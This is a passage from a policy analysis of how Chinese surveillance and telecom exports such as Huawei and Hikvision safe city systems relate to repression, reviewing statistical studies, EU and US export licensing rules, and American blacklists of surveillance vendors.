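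Beraja and colleagues suggest that purchases and worse elections may both result from a government's decision to tighten control, and they do not claim that the technology caused the decline. Their own comparisons support this reading. Countries that bought American AI during unrest saw a similar decline, though the estimate is less precise. For smart city deals alone, the estimate was −0.21 with a standard error of 0.24, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A separate country-by-year analysis did find a decline after smart city purchases made during unrest, so the evidence on safe city systems is mixed.

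Only one of the 21 heavier importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter importers. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

### Building a country that never got Huawei equipment

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a January 2025 paper by Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, examines what happens after the technology is delivered. It uses AidData's records of 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion in total, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Communications projects made up 90% of the value. The largest was a $300 million credit to Indonesia's state telephone company. The median project was worth about $1.2 million, slightly more than a system of 20 cameras at ten points promised to Kampala in 2014.

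The Carters measured repression with four ratings that V-Dem, a research project, collects from country experts: how often the government blocks political websites, how often it shuts down the internet, how thoroughly it monitors political content on social media, and how likely it is to arrest people for political posts. They counted a country as an autocracy if it scored below 0.42 on V-Dem's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1.

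Countries that receive Huawei projects tend to be poorer and more populous than others and to receive more Chinese aid. Comparing them directly with other countries would therefore confuse the effect of the equipment with the effects of these differences. The Carters instead used generalised synthetic control to estimate how repressive each recipient would have become without Huawei.

In this invented example, country C gets a Huawei network after year 3, and countries A and B never do. The numbers are scores for internet filtering.

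| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Country B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average of A and B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Country C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Before the project, C matches the average of A and B exactly, so that average is a reasonable guess at what C would have scored without Huawei. In the last period, the guess is 1.3 and C's actual score is 1.7, so the estimated effect is 0.4. The guess would be wrong if something else had happened in C at the same time, such as a coup or a disputed election.

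The generalised method does not pick weights for particular countries. It assumes that a few hidden trends affect all countries, each to a different degree:

Yᵢₜ = βᵢₜTreatedᵢₜ + δXᵢₜ + λᵢfₜ + εᵢₜ

*Y* is the repression score of country *i* in year *t*, and "Treated" equals 1 from the year the country first received a project above a chosen value. The hidden trends are *f*, and λ measures how strongly a country follows each one. *X* includes protests, coups, presidential elections, income and access to electricity, and ε is the error. The model first estimates the trends from countries without Huawei projects. It then uses at least five years of data from before the project to estimate how closely the recipient followed those trends, and predicts what the recipient's score would have been without the project. The estimated effect is the average difference between the actual and predicted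 scores across countries and years.

The Carters ran this separately for autocracies and democracies. To check the model, they withheld the scores for some of the years before each project and had it predict them. The predictions were close to the real scores, which gives some confidence in the later projections.

### What happened after delivery

Repression rose in autocracies on all four measures. These are the estimates for countries that received a project worth at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets:

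| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Arrests for online content | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) |

The scores have no natural unit, so Carter and Carter compare increases in them with the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy. For filtering, the average autocracy scores 0.94 and the average democracy −1.28, so an increase of 0.399 is 18% of the 2.22 gap. Across project sizes, they estimate increases of 20–25% of the gap for filtering, shutdowns and monitoring, and about 10% for arrests. The effects took a year or two to appear, and some kept growing. Ten years after the first project, the increase in shutdowns had reached about 35% of the gap.

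Carter and Carter (2024) found no clear or consistent effect in democracies. This finding is convincing for shutdowns and arrests, where the estimates are below zero, but less so for social media monitoring, where the estimate of 0.203 is imprecise enough to fit either no effect or one as large as in autocracies. The monitoring result also depends on the cutoff for classifying a country as a democracy. With a cutoff of 0.33 instead of 0.42, monitoring in democracies rose by 0.394, almost exactly as much as in autocracies (Carter and Carter 2024, *Online Appendix*). The lower cutoff adds countries with weaker institutions to the democratic group, and those countries may have driven the increase.

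Some other checks in the appendix also weaken the evidence of increased repression in autocracies. When the Carters switched to a difference-in-differences method, the increases in filtering, shutdowns and arrests became smaller but mostly remained. The increase in monitoring fell from 0.395 to 0.041 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The Carters consider this method less suitable for projects that start in different years and whose effects differ by country. Still, the monitoring result deserves less trust than the results that both methods support.

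V-Dem's experts might also assume that a government has become more repressive because they have read about its dealings with China. To test this, the Carters repeated the analysis with other Chinese aid, weapons and lending in place of Huawei projects, and concluded that these had no similar effect. But autocracies with above-average Chinese official lending had increases of 0.309 in monitoring and 0.186 in arrests, both statistically significant and not far below the Huawei estimates. China's presence may have influenced the experts, close ties with China may themselves encourage repression, or the lending may have paid for some of the same equipment. The Huawei results for filtering and shutdowns are more convincing, because lending had no statistically significant effect on either.

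Another test used Freedom House's ratings of internet freedom. In autocracies, the overall score fell by three to four points after a Huawei project. In democracies, it rose by about two points in most versions of the test but fell by three when the analysis included projects as small as $250,000. Most of the estimates for democracies relied on a single year of data before the project, which is too little to build a believable comparison country.

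The Carters also found no evidence that the spread of internet access, broadband or telephones increased repression, so connectivity alone does not seem to explain the results. The study has no comparison with countries that bought similar networks from another manufacturer, so it does not prove that Huawei's equipment is worse than a rival's.

Protests neither rose nor fell significantly after Huawei projects in either type of country. If the equipment deterred people from protesting, the effect was too small or too uneven for this test to detect.

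### Courts, media and civil society

The same equipment might have different effects in different countries for two reasons. First, an autocrat may want it for different purposes than a democratic leader would. In sub-Saharan Africa between 1960 and 1989, coups and assassinations accounted for 70% of autocrats' exits from power each year, on average. From 1990 to 2021, elections, term limits and popular pressure accounted for 68%. Autocrats there now have more reason to fear protests than they used to, and surveillance helps them find the organisers. Second, a democratic leader who wants the technology for the same purpose may face judges, journalists and campaigners who can stop its misuse.

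To see which constraints matter, the Carters looked only at democracies and estimated how the effect of a Huawei project varied with the strength of five institutions. An active civil society (measured by freedom of association), the rule of law, and a press free from harassment offered the most protection. Legislatures and fair elections gave less consistent protection.

The estimated effect of a project on social media monitoring depends strongly on the rule of law. It is 1.426 − 1.780 × *R*, where *R* is a country's rule-of-law score from 0 to 1. In a democracy that scores 0.6, monitoring would rise by 0.36, nearly as much as in an autocracy. At 0.8 the effect is about zero, and at 0.95 it is slightly negative. The pattern for filtering and shutdowns is similar. For arrests, press freedom made a statistically significant difference, but freedom of association and the rule of law did not.

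This is the best statistical evidence that institutions in the buying country change what the technology does, and the trade data support it. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, and in those that bought it in turbulent years, elections did not consistently get worse. But we can't tell from these findings which institution matters most, because countries with independent courts usually also have a free press, and the Carters tested the institutions one at a time. The same group of experts rates both the institutions and the repression, so an expert with a low opinion of a government may mark it down on both. The Carters present their results as suggestions for further research.

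Democracy alone may not prevent abuse of these systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in six countries, including an American network of number-plate readers, British facial recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. It found many of the same features that make abuse possible in both democracies and autocracies: police access to administrative data collected for other purposes, gaps in regulation, and staff who did not follow the rules for human oversight. The researchers had expected these features to differ greatly between political systems. The six cases were chosen partly because they were well documented, so they cannot show how common these weaknesses are, and the study did not measure whether repression increased. It does show that democracies can build systems with such weak internal safeguards that they depend on courts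 and the press to catch misuse.

### Do autocracies get more of it?

The two studies seem to disagree about who receives Chinese technology. Beraja and colleagues found that it goes disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. Carter and Carter found that Huawei projects were no more likely in autocracies after controlling for population, income and Chinese aid. They also found no link between the projects and coup attempts or natural resources.

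Most of the disagreement disappears when the measurements are set side by side:

| | Surveillance AI deals | Huawei projects |
|---|---|---|
| Main goods | Face recognition and other surveillance AI | Telecommunications, 90% by value |
| Period | 2008–2021 | 2000–2017 |
| Source | Company announcements and news reports | AidData's project records |
| Line between regimes | Polity score of 7 | V-Dem score of 0.42 |
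| Comparison | China's AI exports against its other advanced exports | Value of projects in countries with similar population, income and aid |

Every government wants telephone and internet networks, and a poor country with a large population has good reason to choose a cheap supplier whatever its politics. Face recognition is more useful to governments that want to find their opponents. This would explain why face recognition sales lean towards autocracies and telecommunications projects do not. The Carters draw the same contrast between their results and those of the economists. The studies' different cut-offs for democracy also matter, because many weak democracies fall below the line in one and above it in the other.

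Much of Huawei's equipment went to repressive governments, even without a statistical tilt towards them. Democracies received about 55% of the money, but only because Indonesia's projects were worth $391 million. Excluding Indonesia, autocracies received nearly 70%. Only one of the 20 largest recipients, Costa Rica, had a "Free" rating from Freedom House, according to CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a research brief from a Stanford University centre on democracy and development. In the regression, poverty, population and ties with China account for this pattern, but people living under those governments are exposed to the equipment whatever the reason for the sale.

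### Announcements, secret contracts and missing cameras

Both datasets depend on what companies, governments and journalists make public. American firms might be more embarrassed than Chinese ones to disclose sales to autocrats, which would make China look worse by comparison. The economists cite an American company's press release about a sale to Kuwait as evidence that such deals do get announced, and their main results change little when they exclude American exports. Excluding those exports does not rule out bias in the data on China's own sales. Democracies tend to publish more about public contracts, so Chinese deals with autocracies may be missing more often, and the true tilt toward autocracies could be larger than 22 points. Chinese firms could also have advertised safe city projects most heavily in the poorer, less democratic countries where they hoped to find more customers, in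 which case the true tilt would be smaller.

Secret contracts affect the Huawei study differently. If a country received equipment under a contract that AidData never found, the Carters' method may treat it as a country without Huawei. Repression in that country then raises the projected scores for the other recipients and makes Huawei's effect look smaller. The Carters therefore call their estimates a lower bound. This is right if AidData missed contracts more or less at random. But researchers and journalists may look harder for Chinese contracts in countries where repression is already rising, in which case the estimates could be too high.

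AidData's records also leave out much of the safe city trade. They end in 2017, before Uganda signed its national camera contract, and the Carters used only Huawei projects, which excludes ZTE's system in Nigeria. The 11 African governments in the Institute of Development Studies' 2026 report have together committed more than the value of all 153 projects. The records seldom describe the equipment in detail, and the Carters use a project's price as a rough guide to its sophistication. They say that safe city contracts are almost certainly more dangerous than computer training for students, but their data cannot confirm this.

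Neither study isolates the effect of a camera network. The economists know when a government bought surveillance AI but not whether police used it, and they do not claim that the purchases caused the decline in elections. The Carters mostly measure changes after deliveries of telecommunications equipment, and all four of their outcomes concern the internet. Their results are strong evidence that some autocracies censored more after working with Huawei, but only indirect evidence about police command centres, because street cameras cannot block websites or shut down mobile networks.

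A direct test would need the date each city's command centre began operating and records of arrests, protest attendance or attacks on journalists there and in similar cities without one. Researchers in Montevideo used this kind of comparison to measure the effect of cameras on theft. It would be harder for political repression, because the police who run the cameras usually keep the arrest records too. Cities that got their systems at different times under the same national government would be the best place to start, since national politics would affect all of them at once.

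## Export licences for surveillance technology

Very few of the 1,636 surveillance AI deals that Beraja and his co-authors counted probably needed an export licence over how police might use the product. Many governments require licences for spyware and phone interception equipment, but they seldom require them for street cameras or facial recognition software. Licensing is still the most direct power a vendor's home government has over a sale, because officials can stop the product before it leaves the country.

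### How officials decide

Suppose a European company wants to sell face search software to a police force on another continent. The company first classifies the software by comparing its technical features with the EU's control list, which has more than 1,800 entries. A listed product needs a licence whoever buys it, a rule known as an item control. An unlisted product normally needs no licence unless a catch-all control applies, which happens when the exporter or the authorities know or suspect that the buyer will use the product harmfully.

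The company then identifies the destination, any resellers and the final user, usually with a signed statement of how the buyer will use the software. Officials check these details against embargoes and their own records, and judge the likely use. EU governments must consider common rules on arms exports, which call for refusal where there is a "clear risk" of internal repression. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) argues that this duty is too weak for surveillance technology, because officials need only consider the buyer's human rights record and can still approve the sale.

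Officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on passing the software to another agency. Someone has to check after delivery that the buyer complies, which is difficult in a foreign police headquarters. In 2024 EU governments had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering controls on all dual-use goods, from nuclear equipment to lasers, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

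Item controls are predictable, and customs officers can enforce them without knowing much about the buyer. But a list can quickly go out of date, and it restricts harmless sales as well as harmful ones. In 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses American dual-use exports, asked for views on controlling surveillance technology. In half of the 22 comments, respondents preferred rules about users and uses to a longer list, according to the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024). Exporters pointed out that carmakers use face recognition to unlock vehicles and that airports use it for security.

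Catch-all controls avoid these problems but depend on what the exporter knows. A company that investigates its customer thoroughly may lose the sale, so it has a reason not to look. Germany's export office tries to counter this by warning companies that deliberately ignoring obvious signs may count as knowledge.

### The Wassenaar list

Most controls on surveillance goods follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 governments agree on a common list of weapons and dual-use goods. The arrangement is not legally binding, and each government issues licences under its own law. Wassenaar first listed phone interception equipment, then added internet surveillance systems and tools for spyware in 2013, after reports that North African security forces had used European surveillance products. The list now includes:

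- equipment that intercepts mobile phone traffic or imitates a phone mast to identify nearby phones
- systems that search and index traffic on a national internet network
- tools that create, deliver or control spyware, though not the spyware itself
- software with which police analyse intercepted communications
- some tools for breaking encryption or extracting data from locked phones

The EU's export control list, which follows Wassenaar's, leaves out ordinary cameras and face recognition because they have so many harmless uses. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the surveillance products on the EU's list as "single-use" technologies made for police and intelligence agencies. Governments have been reluctant to add products with wide civilian uses, for fear of disrupting legitimate trade in cybersecurity tools. Adding anything to Wassenaar's list is also hard because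 every participant, including Russia, has to agree.

China does not take part in Wassenaar, so its companies can sell safe city systems without regard to the list. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, requires licences for military goods, nuclear goods, listed dual-use goods and other items connected with national security or non-proliferation. It also has a catch-all control for unlisted products that might endanger China's national security or interests, contribute to weapons of mass destruction or serve terrorism. Officials consider the destination, the user and the intended use, but the law does not name human rights in the buying country as a reason to refuse a licence. A camera network for a friendly government's police is unlikely to fall under any of these controls.

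China has shown that it can restrict AI exports when its own interests are at stake. In 2020 it added speech recognition and personalised recommendation algorithms to a separate catalogue of technologies that cannot be exported without permission. It has not used these powers to stop other governments from misusing police cameras.

### A visible camera and hidden face matching

In 2021, the EU went further than Wassenaar. Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821, its revised law on dual-use exports, created a catch-all control for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items". It applies when a product may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war.

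An exporter needs a licence if national authorities tell it that a product is or may be intended for such a use. An exporter that is itself aware that the product is intended for such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) define awareness as "positive knowledge of the intended misuse". Knowing that abuse is possible is not enough, although exporters must take steps to find out about the risks.

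The product must also be "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons", and it must work by gathering or examining data from an information system, such as a computer or server, or from a communications network. This definition fits spyware well, but applying it to a safe city system requires checking each phrase.

The guidelines exclude cameras that film people in public, including high-resolution ones, because they do not collect data from information or telecommunication systems. Human Rights Watch, however, names video surveillance among the unlisted products that Article 5 might cover. Under the guidelines, face recognition software that searches recordings on a police server could qualify as a cyber-surveillance item, because the server is an information system. Cameras combined with AI could also qualify as a complete system, even if the cameras alone do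 not.

It is harder to settle whether the surveillance is covert. A woman walking past a street camera can see it, but she can't see that software is comparing her face with a list of government critics. The guidelines support the case for control because they say surveillance in public can be covert when someone diverts or processes the data for purposes people have not been told about. But they also say surveillance is covert when a person "cannot objectively expect" it, and SIPRI finds it hard to see how software that uses footage from visible cameras could meet that test.

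The "specially designed" requirement is the largest obstacle. The product must have been developed mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses. A vendor can argue that it developed its face recognition software to identify travellers at borders or customers in banks. That argument is weaker for a police product that combines secret watchlists with identity records and searches of old footage.

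Article 5 therefore excludes the cameras, probably excludes live face matching that police publicly announce, and may cover a tool for secretly searching stored video. This is odd because secrecy is a poor guide to harm. Ugandan police openly said they were using face recognition to look for protesters in 2020, and people are more likely to stay away from a protest if they know about the cameras.

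Businesses asked the EU for concrete examples and case studies, but the guidelines contain no case studies. SIPRI reported in October 2024 that use of the catch-all control had been limited, probably in part because exporters did not know how to apply it. In an expert group on surveillance technology, member states and the Commission decide case by case whether an unlisted product meets the definition.

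### What the EU's licence figures leave out

EU governments received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, for 71 destinations, according to the European Commission. They approved 293 and refused 13, compared with 330 approvals and 20 refusals in 2023, so refusals fell from 5.7% to 4.2% of decisions. Governments refused surveillance items at a higher rate than other dual-use goods, for which they reported 487 refusals and 18,549 individual licences in 2024, a refusal rate of about 2.6%. This comparison is rough because broader licences cover some exports.

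Of the 320 applications, 233 were for phone interception systems, 46 for communication monitoring software and 18 for spyware tools. If each application concerned only one category, the remaining 23 covered everything else, including any unlisted products under Article 5. Licensing officers can therefore have reviewed very few face recognition sales under the catch-all control in 2024.

The Commission lists licence applications by product and by destination separately, and gives approvals and refusals only as totals for the whole EU. If spyware tools appear in one list and Azerbaijan in the other, a reader cannot tell whether anyone applied to sell spyware tools to Azerbaijan, or whether officials approved the sale. The Commission introduced the separate lists in its January 2024 guidelines, although the regulation calls for information on applications by product and destination.

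The Commission says that only a few companies export such products, so fuller figures could reveal who they are. Human Rights Watch replies that the regulation does not require company names and that exporters' confidentiality does not justify the separation. The Commission's concern has some merit, because a country with only one exporter would in effect reveal that company's customers. But the secrecy also prevents the public from checking whether officials refuse sales to abusive governments, which was a main purpose of the reporting rule.

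Human Rights Watch tried to fill the gap by requesting the data from all 27 member states. Seven supplied it. Others said they had reported no surveillance exports, 11 refused, and one did not reply. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, supplied no data. Two governments that asked the Commission how to respond copied its suggested wording almost exactly into their refusals.

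Even the partial data revealed some sales. Poland's figures for 2023 included applications for only phone interception systems, and no refusals. Rwanda was among the destinations, so Poland must have licensed these systems for export there. Bulgaria's list of approvals showed that it had licensed spyware, interception systems or both for Azerbaijan in 2022. Its customers between 2020 and 2023 also included Ghana, the Philippines, Serbia and Uganda, all of which have bought Chinese safe city systems or planned to.

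Rwanda and Azerbaijan both had long records of spying on journalists and activists. Poland's economic development ministry told Human Rights Watch that its review had found no risk of the equipment being used to violate human rights. Bulgaria's economy ministry said it had "zero tolerance for abuses" but would not discuss the exports. The data show that officials approved sales that a strict reading of the buyers' records would have stopped, but they do not identify the companies or the final users, or prove that anyone misused these products.

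The count may also omit other products. Sweden reported no applications for surveillance exports in 2023, yet trade data show the Swedish company MSAB exporting tools that extract data from locked phones, including to India. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that Indian authorities had used MSAB's products against critics. Sweden's export authority explained that tools not "specially designed" for covert surveillance may fall outside the definition. Vendors of face recognition could make the same argument about their products.

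The regulation schedules a full evaluation to begin in September 2026, but the Commission told Human Rights Watch that it would start as early as May. Human Rights Watch wants the EU to publish the exporter, user, value and outcome of each licence application. Publication would make the existing controls easier to judge, but lawmakers would have to change the definition of a cyber-surveillance item to bring street cameras under them.

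### The American proposal

The United States already requires export licences for some police equipment, including fingerprint equipment, lie detectors and electronic tags, under what it calls crime controls. Officials generally approve exports unless there is civil disorder in the destination or a risk that the buyer will use the product to violate human rights. In October 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended this human rights test to products that it licenses for other reasons, but the test still applies only when an export needs a licence.

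In July 2024 the bureau proposed to add face recognition systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", together with their software and technology. Systems that only unlock phones, cars or buildings would not have been covered. The proposal fit safe city systems much better than the EU's definition. It applied whether or not the surveillance was covert, because the bureau thought there was no longer an effective difference between systems that need a person's permission and systems that police can use secretly.

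The proposal would also have required American exporters to get a licence before sending anything on the US control list to "foreign-security end users" in countries under a US arms embargo or on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. The term covered police forces, prisons and other bodies with powers to arrest, search or monitor people, as well as contractors and data centres working for them. A third rule would have restricted Americans from supporting named security bodies, even without exporting a product. It could have covered Americans who gave the kind of technical help that Huawei staff allegedly gave Ugandan police.

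The embargoed countries include Myanmar, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, but not Uganda, Kenya, Zambia or Ecuador. For those four, only the rule on face recognition products would have made much difference. Under the proposal, officials would also have decided case by case where police share a department with ambulances and firefighters, to avoid blocking equipment that saves lives. This makes sense for equipment such as fire engines, but many safe city command centres also combine police work with emergency calls, and Ecuador's ECU-911 passed its camera feeds to an intelligence agency.

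The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the proposal to produce fewer than 200 licence applications, which would have added less than 1% to the roughly 30,500 applications of all kinds it processed in 2025. The number is small partly because the rules covered only products subject to American export law, which leaves out most Chinese-made equipment.

None of this is in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) extended the comment deadline to 15 October 2024, and it had issued no final rule by July 2026. It is unclear whether the bureau has formally dropped the proposal. Its spring 2025 agenda, published that September, contained more than 20 new rulemakings, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). In a summary of the agenda, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists a proposed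 rule to add and remove products under crime controls as withdrawn.

The withdrawn rule may be the July 2024 proposal, which grew out of the 2020 consultation on adding and removing such products. But the July 2024 text only added products, and the withdrawn entry does not mention foreign security users, so it could be a different rule. The firm's summary of the next available agenda, from July 2026, does not list the face recognition proposal as pending, completed or withdrawn.

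A similar proposal, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), is still pending. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it on the same day in July 2024, and the July 2026 agenda lists it among the rules that the bureau expects to issue within a year. It covers military and intelligence users, so it could affect sales to an intelligence agency, but the other proposal was the one that covered ordinary police forces.

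The face recognition proposal looks dormant at best, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's other decisions make a revival unlikely. In September 2025 the bureau rescinded nearly all of a 2024 rule that had tightened firearms licensing, after manufacturers complained of lost sales, according to its *Revision of Firearms License Requirements*. The July 2026 agenda also lists worldwide controls on certain telecommunications surveillance systems as a long-term plan, with no action expected for at least 12 months, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The bureau seems to have other priorities, since the same agenda included a plan for controls on AI technology, as MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026) reported.

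### A voluntary code

Some governments have tried to agree on human rights standards outside Wassenaar. The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in December 2021, at President Biden's summit of democracies. In March 2023 the United States and 24 other governments endorsed its code of conduct. They promised to consider human rights when licensing products that could enable serious abuse, to share information about risks and to encourage companies to check their customers.

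The code helps mainly by letting governments warn one another about a buyer. If Denmark refuses a sale and tells Germany why, a German official is less likely to approve the same sale by accident. But the code is voluntary and adds no products to any control list. China has not endorsed it, so the code does nothing to stop a buyer from turning to Huawei or Hikvision.

### Whether licensing prevents misuse

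Refusing a licence prevents harm only if the buyer goes without the product, receives a less dangerous version or has to wait. Suppose officials refuse 4.2% of applications, as the EU did in 2024, and half of those refused buyers find an equally good product elsewhere. Licensing then prevents about 2% of proposed sales. The figure could be higher, because some companies don't apply when they expect a refusal, or close to zero if nearly every buyer finds another supplier. The EU does not publish which buyers it refused, so outsiders cannot find out what those buyers did next.

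Buyers of spyware have often had several suppliers to choose from. Human Rights Watch found in 2014 that Ethiopia had used products from both Gamma International and the Italian company Hacking Team against critics abroad. Security researchers had already found both companies' software in attacks on Ahmed Mansoor, an activist in the United Arab Emirates. Gamma denied that the products researchers had found were its own. No licence refusal had forced these governments to turn to a second company, but they could probably have continued their surveillance if they had lost either supplier.

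Replacing a safe city supplier should be easier still. African governments already buy from companies in many countries, and Chinese vendors can often arrange a loan as well. If a European government refused an export licence for face recognition software to one of these buyers, the buyer could ask a Chinese company to supply the cameras instead. The refusal might even leave the buyer more dependent on a vendor whose home government asks no questions about human rights.

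Western licensing can still be useful, because China supplies only part of the market. Chinese firms made about a quarter of the surveillance AI deals with autocracies and weak democracies in Beraja and colleagues' data. Germany came second to China in their count of "smart city" deals, though not all of these involved police. If the EU, the United States, Israel, Japan and South Korea all applied the same test, buyers would have fewer choices and might pay more or accept worse software. The main obstacle is that these governments do not yet require export licences for most of the technology they would have to block.

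Licensing could also lead companies to change their products. To get approval, a vendor might remove the tool for searching old footage, limit the size of a watchlist or keep a log of searches that the police cannot delete. Neither the EU nor the United States has published an example of a safe city vendor doing so. The EU's definition lets companies take the easier route of describing a product as general identification software without changing its functions. The American proposal would have been harder to avoid in this way, because officials can test whether a product scans crowds.

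The most realistic aim of licensing camera networks is to delay them, which can be useful even when the buyer eventually finds another supplier. Lahore took years to arrange replacements for the cameras it lost during its disputes with Huawei. Myanmar's government switched on its Huawei cameras in Naypyidaw seven weeks before the coup. A licensing review that delayed the cameras by a few months would have left the army without a working system there on the day it seized power. The army would still have got one before long, since the junta later bought cameras for other cities through local contractors.

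## Blacklists of surveillance vendors

American officials have also restricted Huawei, Hikvision and other makers of safe city equipment by name, whatever product they sell. The main instrument is the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled American goods and technology to the foreign organisations on it. The list doesn't restrict what those organisations sell, so a police force in Uganda or Ecuador can still order cameras from a listed vendor.

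### How the Entity List works

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. It can add an organisation by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). To add an organisation, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the organisation has acted or may act against American security or foreign policy interests, but it doesn't need a conviction.

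Once Hikvision is on the list, an American company needs a licence to sell it a processor for a video recorder, even if the company could ship the same chip freely to other Chinese buyers. A distributor in Singapore that holds the same American chip needs one too. For the surveillance companies listed in 2019, officials refuse licences by default, but they judge a few categories of goods case by case, including equipment for protection against chemical and biological agents.

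The rule depends on the product, not the seller's nationality, so an American company may still be able to supply some chips that it makes abroad. The list has also traditionally covered only the organisations it names, so an unnamed Hikvision subsidiary could buy American parts as long as it did not pass them to its parent. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended the change less than two months later because of trade negotiations with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

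News reports often describe any of the following measures as a "ban" on a vendor, but they do different things:

| American measure | What it restricts | Can a foreign police force still buy the cameras? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Supplying the vendor with controlled American goods and technology | Yes |
| Procurement ban | Purchases by US government agencies, and use by their contractors | Yes |
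| Telecom equipment ban | Importing or selling the vendor's equipment in the United States | Yes |
| Investment ban | Americans trading the vendor's shares | Yes |
| Asset freeze | Almost all dealings between Americans and the vendor | Usually, but banks may refuse to handle the payment |

### Why the vendors were listed

| Date | Companies | Measure | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei | Entity List | National security, citing an indictment over alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran |
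| August 2019 | Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua | Procurement ban takes effect | Security of government networks and buildings |
| October 2019 | Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu | Entity List | Abuses in Xinjiang |
| 2020 | Huawei | Licences for chips made abroad with American technology | Huawei was getting round the 2019 listing |
| June 2021 | Huawei, Hikvision | Investment ban | Links to China's military or surveillance industries |
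| December 2021 | SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu | Investment ban | Surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities |
| November 2022 | Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua | Ban on approving new models for sale | National security |

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves electronic equipment for the American market, has tightened its ban several times in 2026. In June it announced import restrictions on more equipment from Chinese manufacturers (AsiaOne, *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods*, 2026). *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech to cover legacy gear* (Deng, 2026) describes the change as an extension to older Huawei and ZTE products. Since 13 October the ban has also covered devices that other companies make with smart components from blacklisted firms.

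The US Commerce Department put five of the six companies on the Entity List because of abuses in Xinjiang. The October 2019 rule named 28 organisations, 20 of them police bodies in the region, and linked them to mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It did not mention sales to foreign police. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the rule appeared to be the first use of the list against companies accused of human rights violations that did not otherwise involve controlled American items. Huawei was listed five months earlier, before the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan and Zambian officers spy on political opponents.

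Exports were a bigger reason for the investment ban. In his 2021 order, President Biden called the use of Chinese surveillance technology outside China a threat to the United States. But the order restricted American investment in the companies, and foreign governments could still buy their products. SenseTime postponed its share sale in Hong Kong after the Treasury put it on the investment blacklist in December 2021, then completed the sale later that month.

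The United States has punished other surveillance vendors for what they supplied abroad. In November 2020 the Treasury froze the American assets of CEIEC, the Chinese state company that helped build Ecuador's ECU-911, over its support for internet restrictions and digital surveillance in Venezuela. A year later the Commerce Department put Israel's NSO Group on the Entity List for supplying spyware that governments had used against journalists and activists. American law therefore allowed officials to act against Huawei or Hikvision over sales to abusive governments, but they chose other grounds, which gave the vendors less reason to be careful about foreign customers. Hikvision was listed because of Xinjiang, so turning away repressive police forces in Africa would not have kept it off the list.

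### Hikvision's sales before and after

Hikvision is a useful test case because it is large, publishes its overseas revenue and has been on the list since October 2019. The 2019 figures come from Hikvision (2020) and the 2024 figures from its *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

| Billion yuan | 2019 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas revenue | 16.24 | 31.89 | +96% |
| Revenue in China | 41.42 | 60.60 | +46% |
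| Net profit | 12.41 | 11.98 | −3% |

Overseas revenue grew by an average of 14.5% a year after 2019, about the same as the 14.4% growth in 2019, when the company was not on the blacklist for nine months. Some of the later growth came from robots, home cameras and other newer businesses. Without these, overseas revenue in 2024 was 25.99 billion yuan. Even if all overseas revenue in 2019 came from the main business, that business's overseas revenue grew by 60% in five years.

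Hikvision's growth has slowed. Overseas revenue from its main business rose by 8.4% in 2024 and, based on figures in Hikvision (2026), by 4.7% in 2025. Developing markets still provided more than 70% of overseas revenue, according to the company statement *Hikvision releases 2024 full-year and 2025 first-quarter financial results* (2025), and American bans have little force there. In early 2026, management reported strong growth in the Americas, the Middle East and Africa, and the Asia-Pacific region but slower growth in Europe, according to GMT8 Press' *Hikvision* (2026).

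Hikvision's revenue is only a rough measure of the safe city trade, because the company also sells to shops, factories and households. But police customers remained. Myanmar's junta, for example, was still adding Chinese cameras, including Hikvision's, to its network in 2022.

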